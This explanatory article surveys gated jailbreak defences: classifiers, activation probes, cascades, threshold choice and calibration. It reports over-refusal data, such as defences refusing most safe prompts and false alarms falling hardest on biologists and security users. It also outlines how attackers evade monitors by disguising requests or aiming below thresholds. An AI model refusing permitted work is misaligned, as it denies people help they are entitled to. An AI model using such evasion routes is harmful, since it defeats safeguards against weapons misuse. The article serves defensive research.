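# Adaptive defence against jailbreaks: matching the strength of intervention to the detected threat

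## Why a defence should treat requests differently

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets around that training, often by disguising what the user wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is the system's own user and needs only the ability to send it requests. An adaptive or gated defence estimates how likely each request is to be an attack and applies strong safety measures only where that estimate is high, so that ordinary users keep the model's normal answers.

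Safety training alone has not stopped jailbreaks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. In August 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a minimal standard for resisting readily accessible jailbreaks in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and several frontier models did not meet it. Results like these are a reason for stronger defences, but a stronger defence usually makes the model worse for people who are not attacking it.

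### Where a defence can act

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, distinguish three points at which a defence can act. Before the model runs, a filter can read the prompt and block it, or the system can rewrite the prompt or attach a safety instruction. While the model runs, a defence can read or change its internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. After the model has answered, a second model can read the answer and withhold it. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, separate detection, which flags a suspicious prompt, answer or internal state, from mitigation, which changes something to remove the danger. A gated defence combines the two by using detection to determine when mitigation runs.

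Users can rarely tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked their request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts, most of them benign, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A classifier run by the provider stopped 794 of them and the model itself refused another 790, so about half of what looked like the model's caution came from the classifier.

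The detector's false alarm rate is the share of benign requests on which the defence intervenes, and its miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through. A miss does not always lead to harm, because the model may still refuse. The attack success rate therefore measures the whole defended system, as the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output. Researchers often report the share of harmful goals reached instead, counting a goal as reached if any of several attempts works. That share depends heavily on how many attempts they allow. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, put 100 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model. They obtained harmful output for 58% of the requests when they allowed 5 attempts at each, and for 98% when they allowed 80.

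A defence can harm benign users in two ways. It can cause over-refusal, which means refusing, wholly or partly, a request that is safe to answer. It can also reduce fluency, which means how coherent, natural, accurate and complete the answers are. Either problem can occur without the other.

### What it costs to defend every request

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured these losses for 11 published defences on six small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. To measure over-refusal, they used everyday prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and harmless questions with alarming wording from XSTest. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The team also recorded how often each defended model complied with XSTest's unsafe prompts. Those prompts ask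 for harmful things openly, so the last column below shows how a defence affects plain harmful requests, not disguised ones.

| Defence | What it does | Full refusal, ordinary prompts | Full refusal, safe XSTest prompts | Unsafe prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.6–2.8% | 0.4–8.0% | 7.5–31.5% |
| Self-Defend | Has a model examine the request before answering | 4.4–67.7% | 17.2–80.8% | 0–8.5% |
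| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 42.9–44.9% | 11.6–20.4% | 7.0–28.0% |
| Retokenization | Splits the prompt into unusual fragments | 11.1–40.2% | 12.9–30.1% | 13.5–33.2% |
| Self-Exam | Has the model check its finished answer | 3.2–5.9% | 4.8–21.6% | 7.5–25.6% |
| SmoothLLM | Runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt | 1.6–4.7% | 2.4–15.2% | 7.0–28.1% |
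| Self-Paraphrase | Restates the request before answering it | 2.0–7.1% | 1.2–7.2% | 19.1–31.5% |

*Lowest and highest values across the six models, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Self-Defend stopped the most unsafe requests but, on most models, also refused the most safe ones. On Mistral, it cut the acceptance of unsafe prompts from 28% to 1%, but the defended model refused two thirds of ordinary prompts and four fifths of the safe XSTest prompts. Self-Paraphrase added few refusals but made most models less safe. Results also depended heavily on the model, and with Self-Defend, Llama refused only 4.4% of ordinary prompts.

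Most of the defences did worse on XSTest than on ordinary conversation because of how XSTest was built. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts. They attributed the refusals they saw to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases. Everyday prompts seldom contain such words, so a defence that overreacts to them does little harm in everyday use, but every safe XSTest prompt contains some trigger. The perplexity filter is the exception in the table. It responds to improbable text regardless of topic, and the Open Assistant volunteers' prompts are probably messier than XSTest's single sentences.

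Röttger and colleagues also tested a blanket intervention, adding a safety instruction to every prompt sent to an early Mistral model. Full refusals of safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

Current models rarely refuse the safe prompts in this test. In August 2026 Jordan found that six production models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. Luo and Han found no refusals from two recent small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but adding outside defences raised the rate to between 1.2% and 8%. Wrongful refusals are still a problem on harder tests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones more closely, the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

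The losses in fluency were as uneven as the refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems without a defence, 62% when it first had to analyse the user's intention, and 55% under SmoothLLM. The perplexity filter left the score at 81%. SmoothLLM also made the model take about six times as long to answer, because it generates several answers for each one the user sees. These are small models, and larger ones may lose less performance under the same defences, but they would still need the extra computation.

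### The gate and its arithmetic

A gate is the rule that turns a request's threat score into a choice of intervention. A detector gives each request x a score s(x), which may come from a text classifier or from the model's internal activity. The simplest gate has one threshold. The model answers normally when the score is below it, and the defence intervenes when the score is at or above it. The guardrails that Wang and colleagues describe have this form, with "allow" and "block" as the two outcomes. A gate can also have several thresholds, which divide the scores into tiers with a different response for each.

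Suppose that an intervention lowers the quality of an answer by D points on average. Applied to every request, it costs benign users D points each. Behind a gate, only a share f of benign requests reach the threshold, where f is the false alarm rate, and the rest lose nothing. The average benign loss is then

f × D + (1 − f) × 0 = f × D.

If a defence lowers scores by 10 points and the detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, applying the defence only to flagged requests reduces the average loss on harmless requests from 10 points to 0.1. A 10-point loss is realistic, since SmoothLLM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 10.6 points on the harder mathematics questions that Zhang and colleagues used.

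The calculation assumes that benign requests that trigger the gate lose the same D as any other benign request, and that scoring itself causes no loss. Scoring can come close to this, at least in time, since Luo and Han measured no added delay from a pair of input classifiers. D depends on how the gate responds, and if it refuses outright, D is the whole value of the answer.

The value of f may not be small, either. The perplexity filter is itself a gate, and its false alarm rate on ordinary conversation was above 40%. Any intervention placed behind it would still burden more than 40% of ordinary requests.

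A comparison by Luo and Han supports treating requests differently. They tested RPO, a defence that appends an optimised string to every prompt, and PromptGuard, a small classifier that blocks only the prompts it flags. RPO lowered answer quality on normal instructions by 16.3% and attack success by 2.2%, while PromptGuard lowered quality by 0.8% and attack success by 54%. The gap is wide, but the figures do not describe a single system, because Luo and Han measured attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and quality on three others.

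The gate also makes the model less safe than intervening on every request, because the model's own training is the only defence against an attack that scores below the threshold. In a hypothetical case, attacks succeed 50% of the time without the intervention and 5% with it, and the detector misses one attack in ten. The overall attack success rate is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5%, or 9.5%, nearly double the rate from intervening on everything. In exchange, at a 1% false alarm rate, the gate cuts the loss on benign requests a hundredfold. The real attack success rate could be higher, since attacks that evade the detector may also be unusually good at fooling the model.

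### Who bears the loss

The average loss is 0.1 points because one benign request in a hundred loses all 10 points and the rest lose nothing. False alarms affect some users more than others because they do not fall at random. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) traces many false alarms to words such as "bomb" in historical or medical questions. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of the three models shown flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, warns more generally that safety classifiers often wrongly flag content about marginalised groups.

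Professional users can be affected even more. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that a range of models refused 20% of benign biology research prompts overall, and that three models refused more than half. In a hypothetical service, biologists send 2% of benign requests, and the gate flags 40% of theirs and 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall false alarm rate is still about 1%, and the average loss is still about 0.1 points, but the average loss for biologists is 4 points. If the gate refuses flagged requests instead of degrading the answers, biologists get no answer to 40% of their benign requests.

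### Three requests at the gate

Consider a gate with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.4 the model answers as usual, between the two a slower and more accurate check reads the request, and from 0.8 upwards the system refuses. (The numbers are for illustration.)

A user asks for a lentil soup recipe. The adaptive defence gives the request a threat score of 0.01, and the model answers exactly as it would have without a defence. A blanket defence such as SmoothLLM would have made the same user wait several times as long.

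Another user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is about hazardous substances, and someone might want the answer for a bad purpose, but nearly everyone who asks it wants to avoid an accident. The detector scores it 0.5. The slower check classifies it as a safety question and lets it through after a short delay. A defence with a single threshold at 0.4 and refusal as its only response would have wrongly refused it.

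In the last request, the user asks for help with something seriously harmful but disguises it as something innocent. If the detector detects the harmful intent, the score is 0.9 and the system refuses. If not, the score might be 0.2, the same as for many honest questions, and the request reaches the model with no extra protection. Lowering the first threshold to 0.2 would catch this request but also send all those honest questions to the slower check.

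### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The gate in this example is adaptive because the strength of its response varies with the input. It need not learn anything: its detector and thresholds can stay fixed for months while it treats the soup and the disguised request differently. Other defences are adaptive because they change after deployment, for instance when a developer retrains a detector on newly discovered attacks. A system can do both, but learning brings its own risks and does not by itself spare benign users anything. (To complicate matters, Wang and colleagues apply the word to guardrails that alter a prompt in order to neutralise it.)

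In security research, "adaptive" more often describes the attacker than the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that works on the text of the prompt, distinguishes attackers who do not know that a defence exists, those who know it exists but not its rule, and those who know the rule and can optimise against it. It calls only the last group "adaptive" and claims no robustness against them. Its experiments replayed fixed attacks, so they tested the defence only against attackers unaware of it. The distinction matters a great deal for a gate, because an attacker who knows the rule can aim for a score just below the threshold, where a harmful prompt gets the same treatment as a harmless one.

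## How a request is scored: text classifiers, activation probes and two-stage screening

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began by scoring requests with text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) described a pair of classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Training starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what users may get from the model. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals but restrict help with acquiring or purifying controlled substances. A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples or apply known jailbreak methods to them, so that the classifiers learn the same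 content in many forms. To limit false alarms, the team added harmless queries from outside contractors. Listing the permitted topics was also essential for limiting over-refusal.

Because the examples come from the rules, a developer who learns of a new danger can add a rule and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the guarded model answers, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can start reading before the whole answer has been checked, but they keep whatever appeared before the cut. During testing, a software error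 let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The published results come from two versions of the system, which had very different drawbacks. About 183 people actively red-teamed the first version, attacking it to test it. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to deploy.

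For the second version, the team used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds. The guarded model blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The narrow topic probably helped keep refusals low, as the false alarm rate was about 1.74% when the team applied the same methods to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

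Screening the prompt provided most of the protection. On a sample of queries from the red-teaming, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### Activation probes

Text classifiers like these are language models themselves, so each of them has to process the conversation again. An activation probe avoids this by reusing numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At every layer of its network, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. The probe turns that list into a probability of harm:

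p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sum w · h + b is the logit, which σ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05. To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the guarded model, record h, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Training does not change the guarded model, so the probe has no effect on fluency until its score triggers a response, such as a refusal, a closer check or a change to the model's internal activity.

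*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation screening takes for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

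Developers differ on which layers to read h from. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a single layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers in Claude Sonnet 4, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the probe used fewer layers. With all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4% on a set of recorded jailbreak attempts. This was nearly as low as the rate for a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe raised more false alarms on benign scientific requests.

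A probe produces a score for every token, which the detector has to combine. The simplest method is to average them, but this works badly on long inputs. If the ten tokens of a harmful passage each have a logit of 5 and the other 9,990 tokens in the document each have a logit of −1, the average is about −0.99, so the passage hardly affects the result. Taking the highest score would catch the passage, but a single odd token could cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues tried several solutions, including a compromise that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

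They tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. However, the new probe designs did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

Probe scores also come without explanations. *GateWatch* (2026) describes monitors with short logical rules that developers can read, but the best ordinary probe in its comparison was more accurate.

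### The form of a jailbreak and the content of a request

Some detectors look for attempts to get around safeguards and others look for harmful content. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) treats these as separate questions: whether an input tries to bypass a model's safeguards to obtain unsafe content, and whether a text gives substantial help with something harmful. A text that only discusses a harmful topic does not count as harmful.

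A detector that responds to a prompt's framing can wrongly flag harmless prompts that are framed like jailbreaks. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a prompt's goal from its framing and gives examples in which only the framing is suspicious. In one, a request for advice on protecting your own work from piracy becomes a request for a film script about a character protecting their work. The goal is harmless, but many jailbreaks also use fiction and role-play, so a detector that had learned to recognise that style might flag the prompt.

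*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its detector tracks entropy, a measure of uncertainty, through the model's layers. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. On a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.941 with ordinary benign prompts but 0.348 with benign prompts that resembled harmful ones in structure. In the second case, the benign prompts usually scored higher than the attacks, so the detector was responding to structure rather than harm.

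Detectors based on a request's form also miss undisguised harmful requests, but those are the ones the model is most likely to refuse because of its training.

Content detectors can catch a jailbreak without recognising the method of attack. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* reports that content filters detected many published jailbreaks that had worked against a model without a filter. However, a filter on the prompt can miss a goal that the wording hides, and a filter on the answer can miss harm that is apparent only alongside the prompt. Both can also flag harmless text because it contains alarming words.

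### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Even if the prompt hides the attacker's goal, the answer has to contain something harmful to be useful to the attacker. Some defences therefore monitor the model's internal state while it writes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, first recorded a model's activity on 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. For eight layers, they calculated the centre and spread of each group. As the model writes an answer, TrajGuard computes for each new token and each of these layers

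r = d(benign) − d(harmful),

where each d is the distance from the model's current state to the centre of that group, adjusted for the group's spread. The value of r rises as the state moves away from the benign group and towards the harmful one. TrajGuard averages r over eight tokens and over the layers, then blends the result with earlier scores, so that one unusual token has little effect.

If the score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and calls a judge. The judge is the same language model with instructions to label the prompt and the partial answer as safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the answer ends there. Otherwise, TrajGuard resets the score and the model continues.

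Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of attack on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It cut the average attack success rate from 52–75%, depending on the model, to 2–10%. It added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier. It reacted to most kinds of attack within about 18 to 33 tokens on average, but took 86 tokens for the slowest kind, which is enough for several sentences.

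The judge keeps the false alarm rate tolerable. TrajGuard wrongly stopped an additional 18.4% of benign test prompts without it, and only an additional 1% with it. TrajGuard called the judge 0.06 times per prompt on ordinary instructions and 0.47 times per prompt on XSTest, the set of safe questions with alarming wording. People who ask such questions usually get answers, but often after a delay.

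Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, started from a different observation. After a successful jailbreak, models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning about it. The team's method, SafeProbing, measures how likely such a warning would be at random points in the answer. Out of the user's sight, it adds "Note that this is" to the text so far and calculates the loss on the words "illegal and unethical":

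L = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | everything before it),

where the sum runs over the n tokens of those words. A low L means that the model gives the phrase a high probability. If L falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the system stops the answer and returns a refusal. A fine-tuned copy of the model does the checking while the original writes the answer, so the quality of normal answers barely changes.

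When it checked 20% of tokens, SafeProbing raised the share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 31% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B. It wrongly refused 18 safe XSTest prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. Answers took 1.48 times as long. Checking only 5% of tokens cut this to 1.12 times and reduced protection only slightly in most tests. Results on other models were more mixed, and on GLM-4 one kind of attack still succeeded in 39% of attempts.

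The timing of the checks can matter more than their number. Against one kind of attack on Qwen, a single check on the finished answer raised the defence's success rate only from 27% to 29%, while checks during writing raised it to 96%. One example suggests why. The loss was 4.37 after a neutral introduction, fell as low as 0.07 during the harmful details, and rose to 5.29 after some closing remarks about security, so a check at the end would have let the whole answer through. Timing mattered much less on Mistral, where the final check alone stopped 87% of the same kind of attack.

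### Detection without jailbreak samples

A detector trained on known jailbreaks may not recognise new ones. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead modelled how benign prompts normally behave and flagged prompts that departed from this pattern. Their detector, MTK, needs no jailbreak samples, but it does need reference prompts (800 benign and 800 openly malicious).

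At each layer of the model, MTK sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten nearest references are all benign, the average is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are malicious and the next ten are benign, the average is 25.5. This gives a list of average ranks, one per layer. Benign prompts tend to stay close to other benign prompts across layers, while jailbreaks tend to move between the two groups. An anomaly detector fitted only to lists from benign prompts then scores how unusual the new list is.

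Across ten attacks and four models, MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.94. On Llama-2, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of attacks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The 2% figure may be too low, because those test prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied 200 of the benign references. When the team optimised attacks against each detector, MTK still caught 76% of them on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while four other detectors that read internal activity caught between 0% and 28%.

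In an outside test in November 2026, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*) set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts in a curated set of instructions. With Llama-2, its false alarm rates on two collections of real users' prompts were 23.6% and 20.0%. An ordinary linear probe had much the same problem, with a rate of 19.8% on the first collection. Setting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms closer to the target, but it also revealed kinds of attack that the detectors mostly missed, sometimes despite a high AUROC. Changing the reference prompts to catch more attacks of one kind could make a detector catch fewer of another. So a detector that needs no jailbreak samples still depends heavily on which other prompts its developers choose.

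### Reading both sides of the conversation

Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026, after further testing of the first system had revealed attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. These attacks tended to make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues inferred from the gap between the two attacks that attackers could probably find methods that weakened the model less.

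Their solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads the answer in batches, together with the prompt, as the model writes it. To compare it with the older design, the team paid red-teamers to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. High-risk attacks were therefore about half as frequent with the exchange classifier, but it needed 50% more computing power.

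### What a cascade costs and what it misses

To reduce the cost, the team built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and a more expensive one checks only those that the first has flagged. If the first check costs c1, the second costs c2, and the share of exchanges that go on to the second is q, the average cost per exchange is

C = c1 + q × c2.

In the first cascade, c1 was about a third of c2, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 × c2 + 0.10 × c2, or 0.43 × c2. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so reducing its compute would save much more than sending fewer exchanges to the second. In the final system, the first stage was an activation probe, which passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second. Since a probe uses almost no compute, the average fell to about 0.055 × c2, an eighth of the earlier figure.

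The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of a single exchange classifier that reads everything. The cascade accounts for part of this reduction, but the updated second-stage classifier also needs only a third as much compute as the original.

The two stages do not contribute equally to accuracy. Let m1 be the share of attacks that the first stage misses, and m2 the share that the second stage misses among those it receives. The miss rate of the whole cascade is

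m = m1 + (1 − m1) × m2.

An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the cascade's miss rate, m, cannot be lower than the first stage's, m1. Suppose the second stage misses 5% of the attacks it receives. If the first stage misses 2%, the cascade misses 6.9%. If the first stage misses 20%, the cascade misses 24%, and even a perfect second stage would reduce that only to 20%.

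For false alarms, the rates multiply. If the first stage flags a share f1 of benign requests and the second confirms a share f2 of those, the overall false alarm rate is

f = f1 × f2.

The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms, since most lead only to another check and not to a refusal. In the final system, 5.5% of traffic went to the second stage and only 0.05% was flagged for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the first had flagged. The first stage's threshold should be low for the same reason. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set it low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. The main drawback of a lower threshold is a larger q, and so more computation.

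Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. This saves some calls, but the system never rechecks benign requests that score above the upper threshold. When it sent 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though these estimates were very uncertain.

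### The production system

Cunningham and colleagues needed their probe to score unfinished answers, but each training label applied to a whole exchange. Harmful and harmless exchanges often begin the same way, and ordinary training would teach a probe to give these shared openings a probability of about 0.5. The team therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. A token's weight is proportional to e^z, where z is its logit averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has almost no influence on training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises confident false alarms. The averaging also prevents a single token from triggering the probe.

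If the probe flags an exchange, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system combines their logits:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

For example, if the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, a probability of about 0.33. The classifier outweighs the probe, but the result is less certain than the classifier's own score, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.02. Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either the probe or the classifier alone. The size of that gain is a little uncertain because the team chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to measure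 it.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Computing cost is relative to the first row. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues.*

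The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system scored in the background. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is smaller in the table, where the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is in efficiency, as Anthropic estimates that the system uses about 1% of the computing power needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The 0.05% is an average, so the rate is probably higher for chemists and biologists.

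Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the first cascade, because at the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two high-risk attacks. Paid red-teaming can also miss attacks that more skilled attackers find. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

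## Setting thresholds: false alarms against missed attacks

Attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, including 100 attacks, and its detector catches 95 of the attacks. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector also flags about 10,000 benign requests, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. At 0.05%, roughly the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured in production, it flags about 500 benign requests, and 16% of its flags are correct.

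The share of flags that are correct is called precision. It depends on the miss rate m, the false alarm rate f and the base rate π, which is the share of requests that are attacks:

precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of interactions are attacks and the false alarm rate is 1%, precision is 47.6%. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false alarm rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep precision about the same. Developers rarely know the base rate precisely, because they cannot count the attacks they miss, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

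A cascade helps partly because it raises the base rate of attacks among the requests that reach its second stage. If the first stage passes on 5.5% of requests, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does, and these include 98 of the 100 attacks, the base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.18%. The second classifier's flags are then much more likely to be correct.

A threshold with low precision can still be the right one, because a short delay is a minor inconvenience to an honest user, while a missed attack could help someone build a weapon. Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on how the harm from the delays compares with the harm from missed attacks.

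### Deriving one threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a request is an attack. Intervening on a benign request costs C_false, and failing to intervene on an attack costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of intervening is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not intervening is p × C_miss. The gate should therefore intervene when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

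which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed attack does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongly blocked request does 10, the developer minimises expected harm by blocking any request whose probability of being an attack is above 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. About 99 of every 100 requests just above this threshold are benign. The developer knowingly blocks them as a safety margin, so that fewer attacks get through. A threshold of 0.5, a common default for classifiers, minimises expected harm only if the two errors are equally bad.

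With these values, both detectors in the opening example prevent 95 × 1,000 = 95,000 units of harm. At a 1% false alarm rate, blocking every flagged request does about 100,000 units of harm to honest users, so the service would be better off without the detector. At a 0.05% rate, blocking does about 5,000 units of harm to them.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which deals with poisoned documents in systems that answer from retrieved text, writes the same threshold as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ = C_miss / C_false. It treats ρ as a policy choice and tries values of 1, 5, 10 and 20, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.05.

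Developers often avoid assigning a numerical value to harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead set most of their thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The miss rate then depends on how well the classifier detects attacks at that threshold. Fixing the refusal rate makes classifiers easy to compare, but the rate does not carry over exactly to other traffic. The older design was set to refuse the same share of WildChat as the exchange classifier, yet it refused about twice as much production traffic.

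Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on benign cybersecurity prompts that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, how much a single error counts also depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate affects about 10,000 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate. Each missed attack then counts about 1,000 times as much as each ordinary false alarm, even though the miss rate has a tenth of the weight.

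The low weight on security questions leads to more false alarms on them. The probe the team selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary test prompts, but 6.7% of short benign security prompts and 11.5% of benign conversations about security. Under this policy, students and security professionals receive a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

### Scores as probabilities

A refusal budget needs only a detector that ranks requests well. The cost-based threshold also needs calibrated scores, meaning scores that match observed frequencies. For example, 2% of the requests that score 0.02 should be attacks.

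To check calibration, developers sort labelled requests into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of attacks. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of requests in the bin and N is the total. Suppose 900 requests have an average score of 0.02 and 1% are attacks, while another 100 have an average score of 0.8 and 60% are attacks. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029.

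The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides each logit z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = σ(z/T).

Developers choose the T that best fits a separate set of labelled examples. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09. The order of the scores stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot improve the trade-off between false alarms and misses. It only helps developers find the point on that trade-off that suits how harmful each kind of error is to them.

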